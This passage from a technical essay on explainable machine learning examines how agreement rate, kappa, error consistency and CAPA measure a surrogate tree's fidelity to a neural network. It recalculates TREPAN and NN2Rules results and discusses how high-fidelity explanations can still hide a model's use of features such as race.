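A network and a tree can agree on most inputs because both are usually right, even if nobody trained the tree to copy the network. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa distinguishes such agreement from copying.

### Agreement expected from accuracy alone

Suppose two models each diagnose patients with 95% accuracy and make independent errors, so that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of patients and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. With two labels they agree in both situations. If $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the two accuracies, the expected agreement is

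$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_f\,p_g + (1-p_f)(1-p_g)$$

which is 0.905 here. An agreement rate of 90% between a network and a surrogate this accurate is therefore no evidence of copying.

Kappa doesn't separate copying from shared accuracy. If half the patients are ill and both models err equally often on ill and healthy patients, each model labels half of all patients positive. Shuffled labels would match 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.81, although neither model learned from the other. Shuffling destroys a model's accuracy along with any copying, so a surrogate's kappa includes agreement that comes from its accuracy, whether or not it learned that accuracy from the network. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a study of how similarly language models behave, list kappa among the measures that don't adjust for accuracy.

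### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people. They proposed error consistency, which applies kappa's formula to whether each model is right or wrong, instead of to its labels:

$$\text{error consistency} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. With two labels, this equals the agreement rate. Error consistency is 1 if the models err on exactly the same cases, 0 if their errors overlap as often as independent errors would (as with the two models above), and negative if they overlap less often.

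In one experiment, ten people and a set of networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) points out that error consistency equals twice the covariance between the two models' correctness, divided by $1 - c_{\text{exp}}$. It therefore measures whether the models tend to get the same cases wrong. The paper compares 45 vision models with people at recognising silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four had error consistency with people as high as people had with each other, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee high error consistency.

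Unlike the agreement rate, error consistency requires the true labels, so a hospital can't calculate it from undiagnosed records.

### How error consistency can mislead

Models can make the same errors without copying each other, for example because they share training data or because some cases are difficult. Geirhos and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.79 between two networks with different designs, trained separately on the same images. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

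Wrong records can also produce shared errors. Suppose the two independent models, each 95% accurate, are tested on data in which 3% of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. For most of those patients, both models give the correct label and are marked wrong. Their agreement is still 90.5%, but each now appears to be 92.3% accurate, which lowers the expected agreement to 85.8%. The wrong records alone raise error consistency from 0 to 0.33.

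A constant surrogate can also have an error consistency well above zero. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a 97% accurate network finds 35 of them and raises 15 false alarms. A tree that labels everyone negative misses all 50, including the 15 that the network misses. It agrees with the network on 95% of patients, compared with 92.3% expected by chance, so its error consistency is 0.35, although its kappa on the labels is 0. Calculating error consistency separately for ill and well patients removes this effect, and the constant surrogate then scores 0 in both groups.

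The measure is most fragile when both models are nearly perfect. Imagine 200 test cases on which the network and the tree each make two errors:

| Errors in common | Agreement rate | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 98% | −0.01 |

A single shared error moves error consistency by about half the distance from 0 to 1. Klein and colleagues show that error consistency is always 0 if exactly one model is perfect, and undefined if both are. They advise experimenters to aim for an accuracy of about 75% and to stay below 90%. When they added confidence intervals to a benchmark that ranked 52 image models by their error consistency with people, every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours.

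Someone who has to explain an already accurate network can't follow the advice on accuracy, and has to collect more diagnosed cases instead.

Unequal accuracies cap error consistency, just as unequal label frequencies cap kappa. If the network is 95% accurate and the tree 85%, the score can't exceed 0.46, even if the tree repeats all the network's errors.

### CAPA and tasks with more than two labels

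With three or more labels, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Error consistency counts such cases as matches. Goel and colleagues developed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) partly to correct this. In its simplest form, CAPA counts only identical labels as agreement and lowers the expected agreement to

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_f\,p_g + \frac{(1-p_f)(1-p_g)}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of labels. The division by $K-1$ assumes that a model's errors spread evenly over the wrong labels.

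For example, a network and a tree might each choose among ten diagnoses with 80% accuracy. Both are right on 70% of patients, give the same wrong diagnosis on 5%, and give different wrong diagnoses on another 5%. Error consistency counts all 80% as matches, compared with 68% expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.38. CAPA leaves out the different wrong diagnoses and counts 75% as matches, compared with 64.4% expected by chance, which gives 0.30.

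Assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers is sensible for the multiple-choice questions that Goel and colleagues studied, where option "a" means something different in every question. The assumption suits diagnoses less well. If each illness closely resembles only one other, two models that are both wrong will tend to choose the same wrong answer. If they always do, two 80% accurate models with independent errors agree on 68% of patients and have a CAPA of 0.10 instead of 0. Goel and colleagues suggest that one could replace the even spread with how often each model gives each wrong label. That would help only partly, because which mistake a model makes depends on the true illness.

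The full version of CAPA measures how often two models would agree if each drew its label at random according to its own predicted probabilities. Even a perfect copy of a network can therefore score low. Suppose a network always gives the likelier of two diagnoses a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Random draws from the network and a perfect copy would match 58% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance, so the copy's CAPA is 0.14. Someone evaluating a surrogate should instead use the version that gives each predicted label a probability of 1. With two labels, that version is the same as error consistency.

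### Recalculating TREPAN's results

Craven and Shavlik reported the accuracy of their networks, the accuracy of the trees that TREPAN extracted from them, and how often the trees' predictions matched the networks'. With two labels, these three figures are enough to calculate error consistency. Craven's thesis lists two classes for each of the four tasks in the original paper. The two tasks he added later have three and five classes, so the three figures aren't enough for those.

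For heart disease, the network is 84.5% accurate, the tree is 81.8% accurate, and they agree on 94.1% of patients.

1. The error rates are 15.5% and 18.2%, and the models disagree on 5.9% of patients.
2. By the identity that links agreement to accuracy, both are wrong on (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9)/2 = 13.9% of patients.
3. The tree repeats 13.9/15.5 = 90% of the network's errors.
4. The expected agreement is 0.845 × 0.818 + 0.155 × 0.182 = 0.719.
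5. Error consistency is (0.941 − 0.719)/(1 − 0.719) = 0.79.

The same steps give the other rows:

| Data set | Agreement | Expected from the accuracies | Both wrong | Network's errors that the tree repeats | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 71.9% | 13.9% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 80.5% | 3.75% | 40% | 0.27 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 86.5% | 3.45% | 58% | 0.44 |
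| Voting | 95.9% | 84.4% | 6.45% | 83% | 0.74 |

The last three columns are calculated from cross-validation averages, and Craven and Shavlik did not publish them. Error consistency calculated from averages can differ slightly from the average of the values for each tree.

The trees for heart disease and protein coding have similar agreement rates, at 94.1% and 92.4%. But the heart-disease trees repeat nine in ten of their networks' errors, while the protein-coding trees repeat fewer than six in ten. The promoter trees are the weakest copies. They agree with their networks only five percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. They also give the correct label on three fifths of the examples that the networks get wrong, so anyone using these trees to find out why the networks fail would miss most of the failures.

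The promoter figure is also imprecise because the networks misclassified only about 44 of the 468 examples. The share of repeated errors could be between 25% and 54%. For protein coding, with nearly 1,200 errors, the margin is only about three points.

The later trees in Craven's thesis agree with the networks more often than the earlier trees do, although the networks are equally accurate. The share of the networks' errors that the trees repeat rises to 59% for promoters, 91% for heart disease and 85% for voting. For protein coding, agreement rises from 92.4% to 94.1% and the trees' accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1%, but the share of examples that both models get wrong stays at 3.45%. The whole gain in agreement therefore comes from examples that the networks classify correctly. Error consistency still rises, from 0.44 to 0.51, because the trees make fewer errors on those examples.

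### Agreement on the network's errors

A more direct check is to measure agreement only on the cases the network gets wrong. *NN2Rules* did this in 2022 for four two-class tasks: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable to buyers. Each network had two small hidden layers.

The paper compares three surrogates. The "ordinary tree" learned only from the true labels. The "copied tree" learned from the network's labels on the training data. The "short rule list" is the exact translation of the network into rules, without the rules that apply to no training case.

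| Data set | Ordinary tree, all cases | Copied tree, all cases | Short rule list, all cases | Ordinary tree, network's errors | Copied tree, network's errors | Short rule list, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 94.1% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 83.4% | 85.5% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 82.0% | 93.6% | 95.9% | 79.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 53.1% |
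| Cars | 93.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 46.2% | 38.5% | 53.8% |

Every surrogate agrees with the network less often on the network's errors than overall. The drop is largest for cars, where the copied tree matches the network on 95.1% of all test cases but 38.5% of the network's errors. The three surrogates' agreement rates on the car errors fit 5, 6 and 7 matches out of 13, so they differ by only one or two cars.

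*NN2Rules* concludes that surrogates trained only on a network's outputs are poorly suited to explaining its errors, and that rules extracted from its weights do better. The full rule lists do better because they match the network on every input, but the list for the income data contains 12,802 rules. The short lists are less reliable. For the nursery data, the short list keeps 242 of 280 rules but reproduces only about 17 of the network's 32 errors, while both surrogate trees reproduce 28.

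Studies that report agreement on the network's errors should always also report agreement on the cases it gets right, because a tree that gives every patient the wrong label repeats all of the network's mistakes.

### A control tree trained on the true labels

The ordinary tree's score in the last table shows how much of the agreement would have arisen without any copying, which neither error consistency nor agreement on errors can show. The ordinary tree was trained on the same cases as the copied tree and had to classify the same difficult ones, so its score also includes any agreement due to common data or common difficulty.

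On the nursery data, a tree trained on the network's labels copies the network no better than one trained on the true labels. Both agree with the network on 98.4% of cases and on the same share of its errors. On the income data, the tree trained on the network's labels has the higher agreement by less than one percentage point. On the contraception data the difference is almost twelve points, and that tree also agrees with the network on more of its errors. The network is only 65% accurate on contraception, so its labels often differ from the true ones, and the two trees learned from quite different labels.

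The skill score from the previous section puts these gains on one scale, with the ordinary tree as the baseline. The copied tree disagrees with the network 64% less often than the ordinary tree does on the contraception data, 29% less often on cars, 14% less often on income, and just as often on the nursery data.

Anyone who publishes a surrogate tree should also fit a control tree to the true labels instead of the network's, using the same learner, inputs, training cases and size limit. They can then compare how often each tree agrees with the network on the same test cases, and use McNemar's test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Methods like TREPAN complicate the comparison because they also train the surrogate on generated inputs, whose true labels are unknown, so the control has fewer cases to learn from. Fitting a second surrogate without the generated inputs shows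 how much of the gain in agreement over the control comes from the network's labels and how much from the extra data.

Craven and Shavlik also trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3 trees on the true labels. They reported only these trees' accuracy, not their agreement with the network, but the accuracies put an upper limit on agreement. On heart disease, the C4.5 trees were 71.0% accurate and the networks 84.5%, so they can have agreed on at most 86.5% of patients. The limit for the ID2-of-3 trees is 90.1%. TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 94.1%, more than either of the other two kinds could have. For promoters and protein coding, both limits are above TREPAN's agreement, so we can't tell from the published figures whether copying helped. For voting, TREPAN's agreement of 95.9% is above the limit for ID2-of-3 (95.6%) but below the limit for C4.5 (97.0%).

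Another control is to train a second network on the same data from a different random start and measure how often the surrogate agrees with it. If the surrogate agrees with both networks equally often, it has captured what networks generally learn from those data, and little that is particular to the network it was meant to explain.

### When shared accuracy should count

A network's correct answers are part of its behaviour, and usually the larger part. The raw agreement rate is still the right measure for someone who only wants to predict the network's labels, because it makes no difference to them why the surrogate and the network agree.

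Discounting all shared accuracy would also give absurd results. If a network makes no mistakes on the test data, a tree that agrees with it on 99% of cases has an error consistency of 0, although it predicts the network's outputs almost perfectly. Error consistency can therefore supplement the agreement rate but not replace it.

A good score for the control tree also does not count against the surrogate. On the nursery data, both trees describe the network's labels well, so a tree can find nearly the same pattern there without the network. This is useful to know when deciding whether to use the network at all.

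Shared accuracy is much less useful to an engineer who is looking for the network's faults, because it contributes no agreement on the cases the network gets wrong. It can also fall when conditions change. Suppose a tree and a network are each 95% accurate with independent errors, and a hospital moves both to a clinic where each is only 80% accurate. If their errors remain independent, their agreement falls from 90.5% to 68%. Agreement may fall less if the tree repeats the network's errors. The clinic can check this by running both models on its own patients, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses.

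## Judging what a high agreement score allows one to conclude

A tree can match a network on every test case, with kappa and all the class-by-class measures at 1, and still respond to different features, because those measures compare only the labels the two models output.

### Two features that always coincide

Suppose a hospital moves every patient with a positive swab to an isolation ward. Its neural network labels patients "high risk" if their record lists that ward, and the swab result has no effect on its output. A surrogate tree has a single split, on whether the swab was positive. Among 1,000 test patients, 200 have a positive swab, and the same 200 are on the isolation ward. The tree and the network therefore agree on all 1,000 patients, including any the network gets wrong.

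Then the ward fills up, and 80 of the next 200 infected patients stay on ordinary wards. The tree labels all 200 "high risk", but the network gives that label to only 120. Agreement over the next 1,000 patients is still 92%, but among the infected patients it is 60%. A doctor who had studied the tree would expect the network to flag infected patients on any ward, but it now misses two in five of them.

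A larger test set from the original population would not have helped, since it would contain no patient for whom the swab and the ward differ. The training data also gave the tree learner no basis for choosing the ward over the swab, because both questions separate the network's labels perfectly.

Artificial inputs can break the tie between the swab and the ward. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so the two would differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of its queries, and the swab tree would match the network on only 68% of them. TREPAN would therefore choose the ward. An infected patient on an ordinary ward is quite possible, although the old records include none.

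Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Their model uses one number to label each case, and the explanation uses another number that always has the same value.

The features need not coincide exactly. Suppose an ordinary surrogate disagrees with the model on a share $d$ of cases, and the best possible model without some forbidden feature, such as race, disagrees with the original on a share $r$. Explaining that restricted model without the forbidden feature adds a further share $s$ of disagreement. Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem implies that some readable surrogate omits the forbidden feature and disagrees with the original on at most

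$$d + 2r + s$$

of the cases. If each of the three is 1%, a surrogate that hides the use of race can reach at least 96% agreement.

### How readers respond to a misleading surrogate

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such surrogates change people's minds. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

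The researchers then trained a model on records of about 32,000 US defendants. The model used the unwanted features, race and gender, and neither of the wanted ones. They built three rule sets to explain it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the rule sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
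|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | used | not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' trust in the model depended on which features appeared in the explanation, as their written reasons confirm. Explanations 2 and 3 differ in agreement by 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 of the roughly 8,000 test defendants, yet students who saw them reached opposite verdicts on the same model.

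Each group had only about ten students, but the effect is too large to dismiss. The percentages are consistent with 1 of 11 students for the model itself and 7 of 10 for explanation 1, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It is less certain how judges would respond, because the students were answering a hypothetical question, although the researchers had warned them that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

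In a small follow-up, six other students could request different explanations, such as one that split the defendants by race first. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that this remedy works, and forcing a feature into a surrogate can cause the opposite mistake.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, in a way that a linear model cannot fully capture. A surrogate can therefore include a feature the original ignores, as well as omit one it uses.

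A better way to find out whether a network uses a feature is to change that feature in the network's input and see whether the output changes. In the hospital example, changing the ward always changes the network's label and changing the swab never does. It also helps to change features together, because changing one at a time can miss a feature the network uses. If a network flags patients when either of two tests is positive, a patient with two positive tests keeps the same label when only one result changes.

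### Measuring whether the reasons match

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* calls agreement between predictions "external fidelity" and agreement between the decision processes "internal fidelity". It describes a common test of internal fidelity, which ranks the features by importance in each model and correlates the rankings. *Unifying VXAI* lists two other measures. One counts how many of the most important features the models share, and the other compares the changes to an input that would alter each model's label.

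Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, introduced ShapGAP, the average distance between the SHAP values of the network and the surrogate for the same cases. SHAP values split the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output into one share per feature. Each share is the average change in output when the feature's value is added to each possible set of the other features. The distance can be Euclidean or cosine (Mariotti, 2023, *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI*).

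In the hospital example, coding "high risk" as 1 gives both models an average output of 0.2. For an infected patient, both models output 1, so the difference to divide is 0.8 from the average.

| How SHAP fills in missing features | Network: swab, ward | Tree: swab, ward | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the known ones | 0, 0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 1.13 | 1 |
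| Consistently with the known ones | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

With independent filling, ShapGAP shows that the models use different features. With consistent filling, knowing the swab also reveals the ward, so both features get equal credit in both models and ShapGAP is zero. Anyone who reports a low ShapGAP should therefore say how they calculated the SHAP values.

Mariotti and colleagues compared ShapGAP with ordinary fidelity on healthcare and finance data. They warn that a model can perform well on the task while its explanations are unfaithful to the original. The Euclidean version of ShapGAP has no natural scale for judging a result. *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection* (2024) used it to measure how much privacy protection changed an anomaly detector's explanations, and some distances on bank data reached 500. Cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, but it does not reflect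 how large the attributions are.

SHAP values can also misrepresent how a model uses its features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) cites classifiers for which SHAP values, even when calculated exactly, rank a feature with no influence on a prediction above the most influential one. A small ShapGAP is some evidence that two models use the features alike, but it is still worth checking this by changing the inputs directly.

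Matching predictions sometimes come with matching attributions. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) found that surrogates of a simulator had highly correlated SHAP values when their errors were similar. It argues that several different surrogates are unlikely to converge on the same artefact, which is reasonable if the inputs vary independently, as they can in a simulation. In hospital records, several surrogates could all pick the swab over the ward, and their agreement would not show that the network does the same.

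### Evidence from language models

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that give similar answers rely on the same parts of a text. Researchers often study the internals of open models and hope that the findings hold for closed ones, whose internals they cannot inspect. The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It did not train any of them to copy another, so the results are only indirect evidence about surrogate trees.

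The main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each prompt, the researchers recorded each model's log-odds for the two answers, a number that is positive when the model favours one answer and negative when it favours the other. They also deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. For each pair of models, prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between their log-odds, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the effects of deleting the same sentences.

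The median pair had a prediction fidelity of 0.718 and an attribution fidelity of 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced attribution fidelity to 0.168. Measurement noise doesn't explain the low sentence-level figure, because repeating the measurement gave a fidelity of at least 0.913.

The gap between the two medians is easy to overstate. If two models usually answer correctly, their log-odds fall into the same two clusters, one for each answer, and this alone produces a high correlation. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each answer:

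| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Among items with the same correct answer, most of the gap disappears, and it reverses where both models are right. The reversal occurs partly because selecting those items keeps only log-odds of the same sign, which leaves less variation to correlate. The study therefore doesn't establish that models share reasons less than they share predictions, but it does show that high prediction fidelity is a poor guide to shared reasons, since much of that fidelity comes from both models getting the answer right.

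Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for random choice and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other prompts, it picked the right sentence only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would pick the right sentence.

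Even when two models have similar internals, one model's internals may reveal little about what the other's answers depend on. The open models distributed their attention over the text in nearly the same way, with a median squared correlation of 0.904, but one model's attention explained well under 1% of the variation in how much another model's answers depended on each sentence.

### Whether a surrogate that is sometimes wrong is useful

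Rudin objects to surrogates even when their predictions are close to the original model's. She argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using a readable model from the start. Her example is a three-rule model based on age and past crimes that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

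Rudin's figure of 10% is, if anything, too low, because a surrogate can give the right label for the wrong reason. But a reader with access to the network can detect wrong labels by running both models on the case at hand. If they disagree, the tree's explanation doesn't apply. This check takes very little computation. It leaves some cases without an explanation and doesn't detect wrong reasons, but it answers the part of Rudin's objection about not knowing when an explanation fails.

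It also helps to know where the surrogate disagrees with the network. Suppose that a tree agrees with a network on 90% of patients, and that all the disagreements are among patients under 40, who make up 15% of the total. The tree then agrees with the network on only a third of the younger patients but on all the older ones. A doctor could use it for patients aged 40 and over and ignore it for the rest. If the same disagreements were scattered at random, the doctor could not safely rely on the tree for any group.

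Uneven agreement is also a fairness issue. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared the fidelity of global surrogates between subgroups, using small decision trees and models that add up a separate effect for each feature. Fidelity differed between groups, and the group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority. For example, overall agreement of 95% could mean 97% for nine tenths of patients and 77% for the rest. With 200 test cases, the smaller group would have only 20 patients and a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so measuring its agreement reliably requires a larger sample.

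*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) defends surrogates as approximate summaries that can help alongside direct explanations of the original model. It gives the example of a surrogate tree used with curves that plot how the original model's output changes with one input. Where the tree and the curves agree, the reader has evidence from the model itself as well as from its copy. Correlated features are a problem for the curves too, because changing one feature alone can produce an unrealistic case.

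Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which fits what an agreement rate can support. A hospital can use such a summary to anticipate which patients its network will flag, even if the summary doesn't reliably explain why.

### Proving that two models are equivalent

An exact copy avoids the problem of unseen cases. *NN2Rules* illustrates its method with a tiny network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each word in the formulas equals 1 if it describes the tomato and 0 otherwise:

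$$n_1 = \max(0,\ 4\,\text{red} + \text{yellow} + \text{small} + 2\,\text{medium} + 2\,\text{big} - 5)$$

$$n_2 = \max(0,\ 3\,\text{red} + 2\,\text{yellow} + 2\,\text{small} + 3\,\text{medium} + 3\,\text{big} - 5)$$

The network outputs "ripe" if $n_1 + n_2$ is at least 1. For a red, medium tomato, $n_1 = 4 + 2 - 5 = 1$ and $n_2 = 3 + 3 - 5 = 1$, so the network outputs "ripe". The same holds for a big red tomato. For a small red tomato and for every yellow one, both values are 0. The network is therefore equivalent to the single rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and not small.

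The rule holds for all six possible tomatoes, however often each occurs. An exact method applied to the hospital's network would have to cover infected patients on ordinary wards, so it could not return the swab tree. A rule that matches a network on every input shows which features can change the output, but it doesn't describe the network's internal calculation. The tomato rule, for example, contains neither $n_1$ nor $n_2$.

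This certainty takes a lot of computation, because *NN2Rules* works out each unit's rules by combining the rules of all the units that feed into it. Ten units with 20 rules each give $20^{10}$ combinations, or about ten trillion. The method avoids most of this work by listing features in a fixed order, which lets it quickly discard rules that contradict each other. The resulting rule set can still be far too long to read, as with the 12,802 rules for the income network. The method also handles only two labels and categorical inputs, so a number such as age has to be divided into ranges.

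Converting a forest of decision trees into one equivalent tree can also make the result very large. Ten trees with eight leaves each can divide the inputs into as many as $8^{10}$ regions, about a billion, although many combinations will be contradictory or lead to the same label. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* instead selects a limited list of rules, even though the list won't match the forest everywhere.

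Vidal and Ferry note that many exact problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. They also report that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one broad class of such problems a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Faster solvers make more proofs possible, but they don't make a long rule list easier to read. Exact equivalence is therefore most useful for small networks, or when a computer rather than a person will check the rules.

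### How high is high enough

A fixed requirement such as "at least 90% agreement" contains a hidden assumption about costs. Suppose a hospital uses a tree to predict its network's labels. Each correct prediction brings a benefit $b$, and each wrong one does harm $c$. If the alternative is to make no prediction, the tree is worth using when its agreement rate $p$ satisfies

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

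| Harm of a wrong prediction, compared with the benefit of a correct one | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 19 times as large | 95% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

A 90% threshold is thus right only if a wrong prediction does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. This threshold might suit a hospital that uses the tree to plan staffing, but it would be much too lenient if a wrong prediction meant that nobody examined a seriously ill patient.

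The calculation also depends on what the surrogate is compared with. The constant surrogate for the screening network already meets a 95% threshold, so meeting that threshold doesn't justify building a tree. If misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, the hospital needs a separate requirement for each.

No agreement threshold is high enough to justify some conclusions. Lakkaraju and Bastani's third explanation would pass a 98% threshold, but anyone who concluded from it that the model ignored race would be wrong. An engineer looking for the network's faults needs a separate requirement for agreement on the inputs the network gets wrong.

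A threshold is still useful once the purpose is settled, provided the hospital chooses it before measuring agreement. Otherwise the hospital may be tempted to call whatever score the tree gets "high". The lower end of the confidence interval should meet the threshold. If the hospital needs 95% and the tree agrees with the network on 97% of 200 patients, the interval runs from about 94.6% to 99.4%, so the tree does not pass. With the same rate on 1,000 patients, the lower end would be about 95.9%, and the tree would pass.
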